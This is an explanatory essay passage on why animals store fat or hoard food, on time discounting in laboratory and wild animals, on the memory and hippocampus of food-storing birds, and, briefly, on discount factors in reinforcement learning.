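The other side of the trade-off is the risk of going hungry. According to the insurance hypothesis, animals store more fat when they detect signs that access to food is uncertain. *Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* traces the idea to models of birds from the 1980s, which researchers formally extended to humans in 2017. The hypothesis concerns the reliability of food more than its quantity, so an animal that eats well on most days but occasionally gets nothing may need much more fat than one that has plenty every day.

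Experiments on several species have found that animals gain weight when food disappears at irregular times. But animals on these schedules face periods without food as well as uncertainty about when they will happen. Parker, Nolan and colleagues (2025), in *Ability to predict irregular periods of food deprivation improves body-weight regulation*, separated the two. They took food away from 16 starlings for five hours at varying times on half the days of a 32-day experiment. For eight of the birds, the inside of the food bowl turned green an hour before each of these periods. The other eight saw green just as often, but its timing did not predict when the food would be removed.

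The birds with a reliable warning ate less before the food disappeared, although Parker and colleagues had expected them to eat more. They still lost less weight while they had no food. The researchers infer that these birds had learned to lower their energy use in advance, but they didn't measure energy use. The birds also regained less weight afterwards, so their weight was steadier. An animal that knows a shortage is coming can therefore prepare by using less energy as well as by storing more.

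The birds without a useful warning were heavier overall, as the insurance hypothesis predicts. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups gained weight at about the same rate, on average 1.4 grams over the experiment. If uncertainty caused the difference, the gap between the groups should have widened. Parker and colleagues suspect they missed this because they weighed the birds only every three or four days, often soon after a period without food. The groups might also have differed slightly from the start. Their starting weights were not significantly different, but a test on so few birds could easily miss a small difference.

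It is also unclear how animals gain the extra fat. They may eat more whenever they can, and Parker's starlings did eat more as the experiment went on. But in earlier experiments, starlings put on weight while eating less overall, which suggests that they used less energy. The title of a study from the same line of research gives its conclusion: *Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption*.

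The hypothesis could explain why obesity is more common among people who can't count on having enough to eat. But the pattern is mostly confined to women in rich countries, which a general rule about uncertainty and fat would not predict. The evidence that people with insecure access to food consume more calories is also weak. Uncertainty may be one of several causes of human weight gain, but the bird results are weaker evidence about people than about birds.

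### Why low-ranking birds are often fatter

A dominant bird can push others off a feeding place, so it can usually eat when it needs to. A subordinate may find the same food and be unable to reach it. In the worked example, the dominant is like the bird with a 95% chance of finding food, which should stop at one unit, and the subordinate is like the bird with a 50% chance, which should continue to three. Both are trying to survive and face the same predators, but the subordinate carries more fat because its access to food is less reliable. Even with the extra fat, it is more likely to die than the dominant.

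This fits the finding that subordinate willow tits carry more fat than dominant ones. *Testing the mass-dependent predation hypothesis* (2003) similarly found that blackbirds that foraged faster than others had lower reserves in winter. Both findings are correlations, but they are the opposite of what we would see if the strongest and most capable birds put on as much fat as they could.

Poor access to food makes birds fatter only up to a point. When Pravosudov and Lucas cut the average return from foraging by about an eighth, their simulated food-storing birds became slightly heavier at dawn and kept 93 caches instead of 30. When they cut it by a quarter, the birds became lighter than under normal conditions, kept only 11 caches, and had a 19% chance of dying each day. These birds needed larger reserves but could no longer build them. So low reserves can mean either that an animal is secure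 or that it is close to starving.

### Fat or caches?

A bird that stores food can keep some of its reserves in the trees, where they add nothing to its weight. Pravosudov and Lucas varied how long it took a bird to lose half its caches to theft or forgetting. The table gives fat as the bird's weight above 8 grams.

| Time until half the caches are lost | Caches kept | Fat at dawn (grams) | Fat at dusk (grams) | Daily deaths per 10,000 birds |
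|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 0 | 1.55 | 2.33 | 8.1 |
| 5 days | 18 | 1.02 | 1.78 | 8.0 |
| 10 days | 28 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 7.4 |
| 20 days | 30 | 0.70 | 1.44 | 7.1 |

In the model, birds with long-lasting caches do best with less than half as much fat at dawn as birds without caches. The birds gain about the same amount during the day in every case, because they all have to get through the same night, but those with caches keep a smaller safety margin in the morning. Stored food is only a small part of their diet, but it saves lives because they eat it when foraging has failed. The advantage grows as foraging becomes less reliable. At the highest variability tested, birds that could store food died at a rate of 7.4 per 10,000 a day, compared with 9.8 for birds that couldn't.

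Real hoarders seem to fatten only slightly less than non-hoarders. Vinken used 297,078 British records to compare coal tits, which hoard, with great and blue tits, which don't. As expected, the coal tits' weight rose less in winter. But letting the patterns differ between species raised the share of variation that the statistical model explained only from 15.1% to 15.6%, and Vinken warns that such small differences may not matter biologically. Coal tits also differ from the other two species in body size and habits, and three species are too few to separate the effects of those differences from the effects of hoarding.

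The timing of weight gain has been harder to explain. Brodin (2000) argued in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, as McNamara, Houston and Krebs had earlier, that hoarders should stay light for most of the day. But wild willow tits gain a lot of weight in the morning. Pravosudov and Lucas's birds did the same once their foraging success varied from one period to the next. A bird that has just survived a long night has so little fat left that a few bad hours could kill it, even with food hidden nearby.

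Theft affects how much energy a bird should carry as fat and how much it should store in caches. *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects* (Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski) models this choice. In the model, when theft is low and rises slightly, a bird should store more food to make up the loss. When theft is heavy, it should store less and carry more fat, because the extra time needed to forage and hide food is worth less than time spent resting in safety. In an earlier experiment, Carolina chickadees whose caches were robbed stored more seeds.

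In the same model, a hundredfold change in a bird's chance of meeting a predator hardly altered its best weight as long as the bird was storing food. Predators affected the best weight only when theft was so heavy that the bird gave up storing. If the model is right, the return of sparrowhawks should have affected coal tits, which store food, much less than great tits, which don't. But in Furness and Robinson's data, coal tits lost weight at least as fast as great tits in proportion to their size, which again suggests that something other than hawks caused much of the decline.

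### Fattening for a known shortage

Some animals do become extremely fat. Certain migratory songbirds nearly double their weight before crossing a sea or a desert, and many hibernating mammals store enough fat in autumn to last for months. They face the same trade-off as a tit in winter, but their food shortage is long, certain to come and roughly known in advance.

Suppose that only the shortage in the worked example changes, so that the bird has to cross a sea at dusk and will die unless it sets off with all three units. The chances of finding food and of being killed by a predator stay at 80% and 5%. Before an ordinary night, a bird with two units in the afternoon did best to rest, but now it has no chance of surviving if it rests and a 76% chance if it forages. Once it has three units, it should stop, because a fourth would not improve its chance of getting across.

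When an animal should build reserves also depends on whether it can foresee a shortage. A tit, for example, predictably goes without food every night. In Pravosudov and Lucas's model, when foraging success never varied, the birds stayed at their morning weight until midday, gained what they needed by dusk, and stored almost no food. When success varied, they fattened from early morning and carried a safety margin all day. An animal can fatten late and carry the extra weight only briefly if its food supply is predictable, but it needs some reserve all the time if the supply is uncertain. Houston and Bednekoff (1994) accordingly modelled fattening before migration separately from everyday foraging. In the everyday case, birds should generally carry smaller reserves when the danger from predators increases with weight.

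Hibernators also avoid some of the disadvantages of carrying fat. A hibernating dormouse doesn't have to outrun predators, and it burns little energy. But it can't easily replace fat that it uses too soon. *The effects of climate and land cover on hazel dormouse (Muscardinus avellanarius)* found that over about 30 years, British dormice had become lighter in May and June, after hibernation. This may be because warmer and more erratic winters wake them more often, and each waking uses up fat. The average winter temperature didn't explain the differences in weight between years, so this remains a guess.

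## How much does the future have to matter?

Some songbirds and dormice that fatten for a known shortage die before it arrives and get nothing from what they saved. Any agent that gives something up now for a later return runs this risk. The risk affects the agent's time horizon, which is how far ahead a consequence can be and still influence what the agent does, or what selection or training favours.

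### Discounting by the chance of dying

Zwolak and colleagues, in their model of mice and beechnuts, put a mouse's chance of surviving each month at 77.5%. A mouse that stores a seed in October therefore has a 36% chance (0.775^4) of being alive in February. Even if the seed keeps perfectly and no other animal can find it, storing it is better than eating it only if it will be worth at least about 2.8 times (1/0.36) as much in February as in October.

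A longer-lived animal can look further ahead. According to *Parasite Removal Improves Reproductive Success of Female North American Red Squirrels*, females that reach age one live to 3.5 years on average. If their risk of dying were constant, they would have about a 97% chance of surviving each month. The table shows how much more valuable food must become to make up for the chance of dying.

| Months until the food is needed | Mouse: chance of being alive | Mouse: required rise in value | Red squirrel: chance of being alive | Red squirrel: required rise in value |
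|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 1.3 times | 97% | 1.03 times |
| 4 | 36% | 2.8 times | 88% | 1.1 times |
| 8 | 13% | 7.7 times | 77% | 1.3 times |
| 12 | 5% | 21 times | 67% | 1.5 times |

In Zwolak and colleagues' model, the number of young a mouse produces from x seeds is proportional to x/(h + x), where h is the number of seeds that yields half the maximum. The value of one more seed is then proportional to h/(h + x)², which falls by a factor of 2.8 once the mouse has eaten about two thirds of h. A mouse reaches that point quickly in a good autumn. Ignoring theft and spoilage, it should then start saving if it would otherwise have no seeds in February. An agent can discount the future heavily and still save a lot, provided its present needs are easy to meet.

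The calculation treats the death rate as fixed. If the stored food would prevent starvation, only deaths from other causes, such as predation, should reduce the value of storing it.

Some animals respond to signs that they will die soon. Stevens and Stephens (2010), in *The Adaptive Nature of Impulsivity*, describe parasitic wasps that lay more eggs in poor hosts when they detect such signs, instead of waiting for better hosts. But lifespan is a bad predictor of patience across species. Pigeons live much longer than rats but are about as impatient, while chimpanzees wait longer for food than bonobos, which have similar lifespans.

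### When the end is known

The mouse never knows which month will be its last, but an agent that knows when its need will end can work backwards from that date. Suppose a hoard is useful for exactly four months, after which fresh food arrives and the old food rots. Suppose also that doubling a month's food always adds the same benefit. In the last month the animal should eat everything it has left, because leftovers are worthless. In the third month it should therefore divide what remains equally between two months, and in the second month among three. Following this plan, it eats a quarter of the original hoard each month and finishes with nothing.

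Now suppose the food keeps indefinitely and there is no fixed end, only the mouse's 22.5% chance of dying each month. Under the same assumption about benefits, the best plan is to eat 22.5% of the remaining food each month.

| Month | Known end: eaten | Known end: left | No known end: eaten | No known end: left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 17.4% | 60.1% |
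| 3 | 25% | 25% | 13.5% | 46.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% | 10.5% | 36.1% |

The two animals have similar prospects, since the second will use its hoard for 4.4 months on average. But after four months the first has nothing left, while the second, if it is still alive, has more than a third of its hoard.

Most real animals are somewhere in between. The length of a winter night is predictable but the next morning's food is not, so a small bird does best to have some fat left at dawn. Red squirrels in the Yukon eat their stored cones all winter and at least into spring, according to *Seasonal, spatial, and maternal effects on gut microbiome in wild red squirrels*, and fresh cones become available in July. But cones stay edible for years and some crops fail almost completely, so cones left over in July are still worth having. Backward reasoning predicts an empty store at the end of a period only if leftover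 food would have no use afterward.

### Breeding on savings or on income

Raising young takes a lot of energy, and animals differ in how far ahead they gather it. Capital breeders use energy they stored before the breeding period, while income breeders use energy they take in during it. *Shift from income breeding to capital breeding with latitude* gives baleen whales and true seals as examples of capital breeders, and toothed whales and eared seals as examples of income breeders. Most species probably fall between the two extremes.

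According to *Capital-income breeding in wild boar*, plenty of food during the breeding season favours income breeding, while a gap between when food is available and when the young need it favours capital breeding. A large body also favours capital breeding, because reserves are a smaller burden to carry. Even capital breeders, especially migratory ones, often rely on current food more than biologists had assumed. *State-dependent capital and income breeding* suggests this is because excess stores are a burden to carry.

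An animal can save for one purpose and not for another. Hoary marmots have to fatten for winter because they hibernate, but *Ecological, Evolutionary and Social Constraints on Reproductive Effort* concludes that they are income breeders, which means they fuel reproduction with current food rather than stored reserves. Females that bred ended the season with lower reserves, but this had no measurable effect on their survival or on whether they bred the next year. Marmots given unlimited rabbit chow were not significantly heavier by autumn.

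The environment alone doesn't determine an animal's strategy, either. *From Income to Capital Breeding* compares four weevil species that live together and lay their eggs in the same acorns. The species differed in how much they relied on stored energy, although theory predicted one best strategy for that environment.

Two squirrel species also differ in whether they breed more before food becomes plentiful. *Siberian flying squirrels do not anticipate future resource abundance* found that females had second litters after food, including the alder catkins they had stored, had been plentiful, but not when it was about to become plentiful. Yukon red squirrels have larger litters in the months before a bumper crop of cones. *Fitness consequences of peak reproductive effort in a resource pulse system*, which followed 548 of these females, found that those with a high peak in reproductive effort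 generally had more offspring over their lifetimes, particularly when the peak coincided with a bumper crop. The red squirrels may only be responding to a cue that precedes the cones, but that is enough to match their breeding to future food.

### Seconds in the laboratory, months in the wild

In experiments, the same kinds of animals often seem unable to wait. The usual test offers a hungry animal a choice between a small amount of food soon and a larger amount later. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter et al., 2015) cites a review of three such experiments in which the later option gave three times as much food. Rats chose it 20% of the time and pigeons 3%.

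A hyperbolic formula describes these choices well. If A is the amount of food, d the delay and k a measure of impatience, the value of the delayed food is

V = A/(1 + kd)

*The domain specificity of intertemporal choice in pinyon jays* (Stevens, Kennedy and colleagues, 2016) measured how long twelve jays would wait for three pellets instead of taking one immediately. On average, the birds became indifferent at a delay of 8 seconds, though individuals ranged from 2 to 25 seconds. Setting 3/(1 + 8k) equal to 1 gives a hyperbolic discount rate, k, of 0.25 per second. At that rate, a nut that the bird will eat in four months would be worth less than one two-millionth of a nut now. Yet pinyon jays hide up to 25,000 pine nuts each autumn, and pine nuts make up as much as 95% of their winter food.

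One possible explanation for the impatience is that delayed food often disappears. If interruptions such as thieves or predators come at a constant rate, λ, the value of delayed food falls exponentially:

V = Ae^(−λd)

To make a jay indifferent at 8 seconds, λ would have to be about 0.14 per second, so the bird would lose half of its delayed meals within five seconds. Stevens and Stephens doubt that interruptions in nature are anywhere near this common. They also cite experiments on birds and people in which adding interruptions did not make the subjects choose the sooner reward more often.

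The exponential formula also can't explain why animals switch preferences when both rewards are delayed by the same extra time. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference Reversal*, found that all their pigeons preferred a small reward after a hundredth of a second to a larger one four seconds later, but switched to the larger reward as both delays grew. An exponential discounter would never switch, because the extra delay reduces both values by the same proportion. A hyperbolic discounter can switch if, for example, k is 0.25 and the choice is between one pellet now and three pellets after 12 seconds. The three pellets are worth 0.75, less than the one pellet now, but adding 12 seconds to both delays makes the three pellets worth 0.43 and the single pellet 0.25.

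Interruptions could produce hyperbolic discounting if the animal didn't know how common they were. Averaging e^(−λd) over an exponential distribution of possible interruption rates λ with mean k gives exactly 1/(1 + kd). The discount rate falls with delay because a long wait without an interruption suggests that interruptions are rare. But the jays' k would require an average of one interruption every four seconds. Kagel, Green and Caraco (1986), in *When foragers discount the future*, proposed that discounting might be an adaptation to uncertainty, but couldn't rule out that it is simply a limitation.

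### A short-sighted rule that can work well

Stephens and Anderson (2001) suspected that the usual test, in which taking one option removes the other for good, was misleading because animals seldom face that choice in the wild. More often, an animal is already feeding in a patch and has to decide whether to stay or move on. Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays both kinds of decision.

In the choice task, a jay waited, then picked either two pellets after a short delay or four after a longer one. In the patch task, it waited, got two pellets after the short delay, and could then stay for two more or leave and begin the next wait. Stephens and Anderson matched the total food and time across the two tasks, so staying was equivalent to picking the larger reward. The jays did much better in the patch task, where they usually stayed when staying gave more food in the long run and left when it didn't.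 In the choice task, they often took the smaller reward even when that meant less food overall.

Stephens and Anderson argued that the jays might be using the same rule in both tasks, which is to take whatever gives the most food per second until the next meal. Suppose the wait is 90 seconds, the short delay is 5 seconds and the long delay is 60 seconds.

| What is compared | Smaller reward, or leaving | Larger reward, or staying |
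|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate, either task | 2 pellets in 95 seconds (1.3 a minute) | 4 pellets in 150 seconds (1.6 a minute) |
| Short-term rule, choice task | 2 pellets in 5 seconds (24 a minute) | 4 pellets in 60 seconds (4 a minute) |
| Short-term rule, patch task | 2 pellets in 95 seconds (1.3 a minute) | 2 pellets in 55 seconds (2.2 a minute) |

The rule gives the wrong answer in the choice task because it leaves out the wait before the next choice. In the patch task, a bird that leaves has to wait before it eats again, so the rule includes that wait.

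This holds for any amounts and times. Let B1 be the first amount of food, B2 the extra amount for staying, τ the wait, t1 the first delay and t2 the extra delay. Staying gives a higher long-run rate if

(B1 + B2)/(τ + t1 + t2) > B1/(τ + t1)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves

B2/t2 > B1/(τ + t1)

which is the short-term comparison. The short-term rule may even be more accurate, because animals judge short intervals better than long ones. It is easier to tell 3 seconds from 5 than 11 from 13.

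The first serious objection came from Stephens's own laboratory. *Choice and context* (Stephens and McLinn, 2003) tested blue jays again and found that the short-term rule did not account for both tasks. Any single rule that covers both is probably more complicated. The paper did support part of the argument, since the jays seemed to treat the wait and the first delay as one delay.

In *Pigeons' (Columba livia) Intertemporal Choice in Binary-Choice and Patch-Leaving Contexts*, Gomes-Ng, Gray and Cowie (2024) found that six pigeons took the smaller reward in a choice task but stayed for the larger one in a patch task, as the theory predicts. But when staying brought the smaller reward, the pigeons still stayed, even if the delay to both rewards was the same. Their apparent patience was therefore at least partly a preference for staying put. Blue jays didn't behave this way in the same version,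 perhaps because they store food in many places and are used to moving on.

Gomes-Ng and colleagues also question whether staying requires any patience. In the table's patch task, the jay is really choosing between two pellets in 55 seconds and two in 95, so staying gets it food sooner. The "impulsive" choice also sometimes yields more food per minute. In their own experiment, counting the 40-second wait, two servings after 5 seconds gave 2.7 servings a minute, while four servings after 60 seconds gave 2.4.

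A single rule is therefore doubtful, but the claim that animals decide better in more natural tasks has wider support. Rats tolerated longer delays in the patch task, and people chose the larger reward more often, although another study of people found no difference. Sutlief and colleagues similarly note in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* that animals are close to optimal when deciding whether to accept an opportunity, but biased towards the sooner reward when choosing between two. These results are a good reason not to use impatience in the laboratory to measure how far ahead an animal can act. They don't explain hoarding, because an animal following a rule that covered only the time up to its next meal would never store food for winter.

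### Long horizons for some things only

Stevens, Kennedy and colleagues found no significant link between how much jays stored and how long they waited for pellets. If hoarding came from a general ability to wait, the jays that stored most should also have waited longest. The researchers then shortened the days for half of their birds, as happens in autumn. These birds stored an average of 12.8 nuts per session, compared with 5.5 for the others, but chose the larger, later reward about as often, in 58% of trials compared with 64%. With only six birds in each group, the experiment could have missed even a large difference. Still, the researchers plausibly reason that a bird as patient about eating as it is about storing might hide all its food and starve.

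Other species' patience also seems to depend on how they feed. Marmosets gnaw holes in bark and wait for sap, while the closely related tamarins have to grab insects quickly. In a test like the jays', marmosets waited almost twice as long as tamarins. Some jays will pass up food they can have immediately for a worm they like better, but the University of Cambridge's *Just like humans, more intelligent jays have greater self-control* reports that they stopped waiting when the worm was always out of reach.

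An animal may store food without representing how long it will wait to recover it. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, gave eight jays mealworms and three trays to hide them in. The trays came back after 1, 25 and 49 hours, and the birds put about as many worms in the first to return as in the last. In a second experiment, jays hid 5.2 of 20 worms when the tray would return after seven minutes and 5.0 when it would return after 26 hours. Thom and Clayton caution that the birds may never have learned the delays. But scrub-jays keep storing food even when they get no feedback from recovering it, so at least part of the urge doesn't depend on expecting to recover the food.

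Natural selection can favor behavior whose benefits come too late to motivate the individual animal. An urge to hide nuts in October can spread because it helps birds survive in spring, whether or not any bird connects the two. Later benefits also count for less in selection, because a bird may die before receiving them, but this discount builds up over months, while the one in the pellet experiments builds up over seconds. Experiments on foresight test how much a bird's own planning adds to the inherited urge.

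### The discount factor in machine learning

In reinforcement learning, developers usually set the weight on the future directly, through a number called the discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives the quantity that training tries to increase as

G = R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …

where R1 is the next reward, R2 the one after it, and so on. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. A γ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, 0.99 about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. This is not a sharp cut-off. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value, and it takes about 300 steps to cover 95% of the total weight.

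The mouse's monthly survival rate acts as a discount factor. A γ of 0.775 gives a horizon of 4.4 months, which is also how long the mouse could expect to use its hoard. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) makes the general point that training with a discount prepares a system for a task that might end at any moment.

Suppose an agent can give up one unit of reward now to gather a resource that will bring in three later. With γ at 0.9, this is worthwhile only if the return comes within 10 steps. With γ at 0.99, the agent can wait up to 109 steps. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs (2026)* reports a similar effect for gathering information. On two tasks that required several observations, an agent designed to value information did no better than an ordinary planner when γ was 0.9. When γ was 0.99, its success rate was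 higher than the planner's by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent take more. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning (2026)* gives an example of a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With a discount factor of γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 when γ is 0.5 but only about 0.5 when γ is 0.99, because the later loss then nearly cancels the gain. Whether a long horizon favours acquisition or restraint therefore depends on whether the benefits or the harms come late.

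Many training tasks also last for a set number of steps. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning (2016)* says that an agent with such a horizon "does not care what happens" after the last step. Like the animal whose hoard will rot in four months, the agent gains nothing from resources it still holds at the end, unless the developers reward it for them.

The horizon developers care about can differ from the one an agent should plan with. *POMRL (2022)* considers agents that learn how their world works from limited data. Their errors build up the further ahead they plan, so planning over a shorter horizon than the one developers care about can give better results. The best planning horizon gets longer as the agents get more data. Similarly, a blue jay that judges short intervals more accurately than long ones may get more food overall by considering only short-term rewards.

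The discount factor is part of training, and the finished policy need not contain it. A system trained with a γ of 0.999 may have learned only habits that respond to immediate cues, like a jay that hides nuts because the days are short. Conversely, if gathering resources at the start of a 100-step task increases reward by step 50, training will reinforce it, and the system may keep gathering when given a task with no end. A system that had somehow acquired a goal about the distant future could also plan years ahead, even if no training task lasted an hour. Developers can infer what they rewarded from γ and the length of the training tasks, but they have to test the system on longer tasks to find out how far ahead it acts.

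## How much memory and foresight does hoarding take?

An inherited urge to hide nuts helps a jay in spring only if it finds the nuts again. A good memory raises the chance of finding them, which is r in the storing inequality. Foresight is a separate ability, since a bird may remember exactly where it hid a seed without having known at the time that it would need the seed later.

### Why scattered food takes more memory

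A red squirrel that keeps thousands of cones in one heap has to remember only one place, while a willow tit may use 50,000 places in a year. Healy (2022), in *Adding the neuro to cognition*, points out that scattering food spares an animal the work of guarding a larder, because a thief that happens on one seed doesn't learn where the others are. The owner will also have trouble finding them unless it remembers its hiding places, or chooses them in a way that it can retrace and other animals can't.

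A bird can recover its caches with very little memory by returning to the areas where it usually hides food. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that chickadees in an experimental arena had favourite caching areas, which stayed the same over time and differed from bird to bird. Suppose a wood has S possible hiding places and a bird hides H seeds, all within one quarter of those places. A rival that searches the whole wood finds a seed in H/S of the places it checks. The owner, searching only its own quarter, finds one in H/(S/4), or 4H/S, which is four times the rival's rate. It has this advantage without remembering any individual cache, at least until the rival notices where it searches.

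Real birds are more precise than that. Sherry describes a field experiment in which marsh tits hid slightly radioactive sunflower seeds, which let researchers locate the caches. The researchers then placed two more seeds in similar spots, one 10 centimetres and the other 100 centimetres from each cache. The cached seeds disappeared after 7.7 daylight hours on average, compared with 13.5 hours for the seeds 10 centimetres away and 20.4 hours for those farther off. In 93 of 121 cases, the cached seed disappeared before the seed nearest to it. A bird that only knew which area to search would have taken either seed first about equally often.

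Laboratory work also rules out smell and sight of the food as the way the birds find their caches. Captive marsh tits and black-capped chickadees hid about 12 seeds and took back half of them the next day. The experimenters then removed the rest. When the birds searched again a day later, they went to the places where they had left seeds and not to the ones they had already emptied.

In another experiment, described by Brodin, marsh tits hid seeds with a plastic cup over one eye. They found the seeds as well as usual with the same eye covered, but searched at random when the cup was moved to the other eye. In small songbirds, the nerves from each eye cross completely to the opposite side of the brain, so only the half that received input from the uncovered eye during hiding held a memory of where the seeds were.

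This memory may be simpler than a person's recollection of an event. Smulders, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations*, studied coal tits and concluded that the birds rely mostly on familiarity, which means recognising a place without recalling the occasion that made it familiar. Hoarders may also reduce how much they have to remember by keeping different foods in different places. *Caching for where and what* cites work on rats in a 12-arm maze, which needed fewer visits to collect their favourite foods when each kind of food was always in the same arms.

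### The hippocampus and its critics

The hippocampus is a part of the brain that helps animals remember places. Sherry and Anthony Vaccarino removed it from black-capped chickadees. The birds still hid seeds and searched for them as intensely as other chickadees, but their searches were no more accurate than chance. Chickadees with similar damage elsewhere in the brain found their seeds normally.

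To find out what the birds had lost, Sherry and Vaccarino hid six seeds among 72 holes. The birds without a hippocampus did badly when the seeds were always in the same six holes, but did as well as the other birds when the seeds moved and a small card marked each hole that held one. They could still see, learn and look for food, so the damage had mainly affected their memory for places.

If memory for places matters to hoarders, species that hoard more should have a larger hippocampus. Brodin compares ten species of the tit family. The highly specialised hoarders have 2.25 cubic millimetres of hippocampus per gram of body mass, the moderate hoarders 1.17 and the non-hoarders 1.04. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but almost all of it comes from the specialists.

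Healy, by contrast, writes that the largest gap is between species that store food and species that don't. The choice of measure may explain the disagreement. Some researchers compare the hippocampus with body mass and others with forebrain volume. According to Brodin, researchers have measured forebrain volume by two methods that give very different results. The ten species are also related, so they provide less evidence than ten independent cases would.

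A larger hippocampus doesn't prove that a bird remembers more. The psychologist Euan Macphail had argued that when two species score differently on a test, the cause may be their eyesight, attention or motivation. In 2001, he and Johan Bolhuis questioned whether selection had given food-storing birds a specialised memory, beyond the general learning abilities they share with other animals.

The early experiments gave critics good reason for doubt. According to Healy, storing species often did somewhat better than non-storing ones on tests of spatial memory, but the difference was often too small to be statistically significant. At first, storers seemed to rely on the position of food and non-storers on its colour. Then researchers found that great tits, which don't store food, also prefer position once they have enough experience, and that mountain chickadees, which store a lot of it, prefer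 colour in some tasks.

A narrower finding held up. In *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, Biegler, McGregor and colleagues found that coal tits remembered places for longer than great tits did, but did not remember more places at once or remember them more exactly. Healy adds that most laboratory tests used much shorter delays than those between hiding and recovering food in the wild.

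A food-storing bird's hippocampus grows as the bird gains experience of storing, so a large hippocampus could be a result of hoarding rather than an inherited aid to it.

Researchers replied to these objections by comparing birds of the same species, which differ much less in body, senses and habits. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* calls this an elegant solution to the problems with comparing species. Black-capped chickadees from Alaska stored more food than those from Colorado, recovered a larger share of it and had a larger hippocampus. Later studies found a similar trend from Alaska to Kansas, even in birds raised in captivity, so experience in the wild can't fully explain it. Healy, who had published several of the inconclusive comparisons between species, is now convinced that food storing selects for better spatial memory and a bigger hippocampus.

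### Do chickadees with better memories live longer?

The most direct evidence comes from wild mountain chickadees in California's Sierra Nevada. Researchers have fitted hundreds of birds with electronic tags and put up groups of eight feeders with motorised doors. Only one of the eight opens for a given bird, and the feeders record how many wrong ones it tries first. A bird that tried them in random order, without repeating any, would make 3.5 mistakes on average. After four days the researchers assign every bird to a new feeder to test reversal learning, which is how quickly it can drop the old habit and learn again.

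In *Natural Selection and Spatial Cognition in Wild Food-Caching Mountain Chickadees* (2019), Sonnenberg and colleagues found that adults did better than first-year birds on both tests. But birds tested in their first year and again in their second winter did not improve significantly, so the adults probably did better because poor learners had died. First-year birds that survived to their second winter had indeed done better on the first test than those that didn't.

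The reversal test fits this account less well. Adults did better on it too, and individuals didn't improve at it either, but scores on it did not predict which young birds would survive. The study may have missed a weak effect, or something else may explain why adults did better than first-year birds.

*Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole lives of 227 birds, which lived 2.1 years on average and 8 at most. Its statistical model predicts a lifespan of 3.1 years for birds with the best spatial scores and 1.2 years for those with the worst. Each extra mistake per trial was associated with a life about a third shorter. The link was only slightly weaker when the analysis excluded the 49 young birds that had died in their first winter.

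These are correlations, and general health could explain why better learners lived longer. But if it did, reversal scores should also have predicted lifespan, and they had no significant link with it. The feeders didn't keep the good learners alive either, since every bird got a seed at the end of each trial and poor learners completed as many trials as good ones. Nobody counted how many caches each bird recovered, so it is a reasonable but untested assumption that birds with good scores at the feeders had more food in January.

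Welklin and colleagues suggest that the best-scoring birds may have 14 more offspring than the worst, from two extra breeding seasons with seven eggs each. But those 14 offspring are eggs, and in a stable population most eggs never become breeding adults.

Selection can improve memory over generations only if differences in memory are also heritable. Welklin and colleagues cite genetic studies that found heritable differences in their chickadees. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (Vámos, McCallum and Shaw, 2025) describes the evidence for wild animals in general as sparse and mixed.

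Memory may also affect where animals hide food. Vámos and Shaw (2025), in *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice*, tested wild toutouwai, a New Zealand songbird, and found that those with better memories carried food farther before hiding it. Widely spaced caches are probably harder for thieves to find, so a good memory may help the owner both protect its food and find it again. The toutouwai's memory declined with age, but the chickadees' doesn't, at least within their natural lifespan. Heinen, Pitera and colleagues (2021), in *Specialized spatial cognition is associated with reduced cognitive senescence*, link this to the chickadees' specialised memory.

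### What does a good memory cost?

Chickadees from milder places have smaller hippocampi and do worse on spatial tests than those from harsher ones. This hints that better memory has drawbacks that outweigh its benefits where winters are mild, though selection for memory may simply be weaker there.

One likely drawback of a larger hippocampus is that it needs more energy. Brodin notes that nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, and *Small scale, elevation- and environmental-related differences in life history strategies* suggests that chickadee parents in harsh places may need to invest more in each chick, partly to support its brain development. We can't tell from either point how much more food a bird with a larger hippocampus has to find.

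Good memory may also slow relearning. A bird that clearly remembers last week's feeder could keep going back to it after the food has moved. *Spatial memory and cognitive flexibility trade-offs*, by Tello Ramos, Branch and colleagues, reviews evidence that more flexible animals retain memories less well. But in the largest chickadee sample described here, 207 birds that took both tests, spatial scores had no detectable relationship with reversal scores. A strong trade-off should have shown up in that sample, though a weak one might not have. Four days at a feeder is also a short time to form a memory that is hard to drop.

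Brodin proposes another trade-off, between remembering places and solving new problems. The great tit, which doesn't store food, is the most inventive member of the tit family in Europe. Brodin collected reports of unusual foraging from the Swedish public, and 20 of the 90 most reliable ones described great tits pecking on windows to get someone to refill an empty feeder. Hoarding tits also do worse than great tits in experiments on problem-solving and on learning by watching others.

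Yet Brodin himself notes that in North America, people have seen black-capped chickadees, which are hoarders, master techniques that only the great tit uses in Europe. North America has no great tits, so the European contrast may owe as much to great tits dominating the gardens as to any limit on what a small brain can do. Of all these drawbacks, the energy needed to run nerve tissue is the best established, and slower relearning is still uncertain.

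### How much stored food do animals recover?

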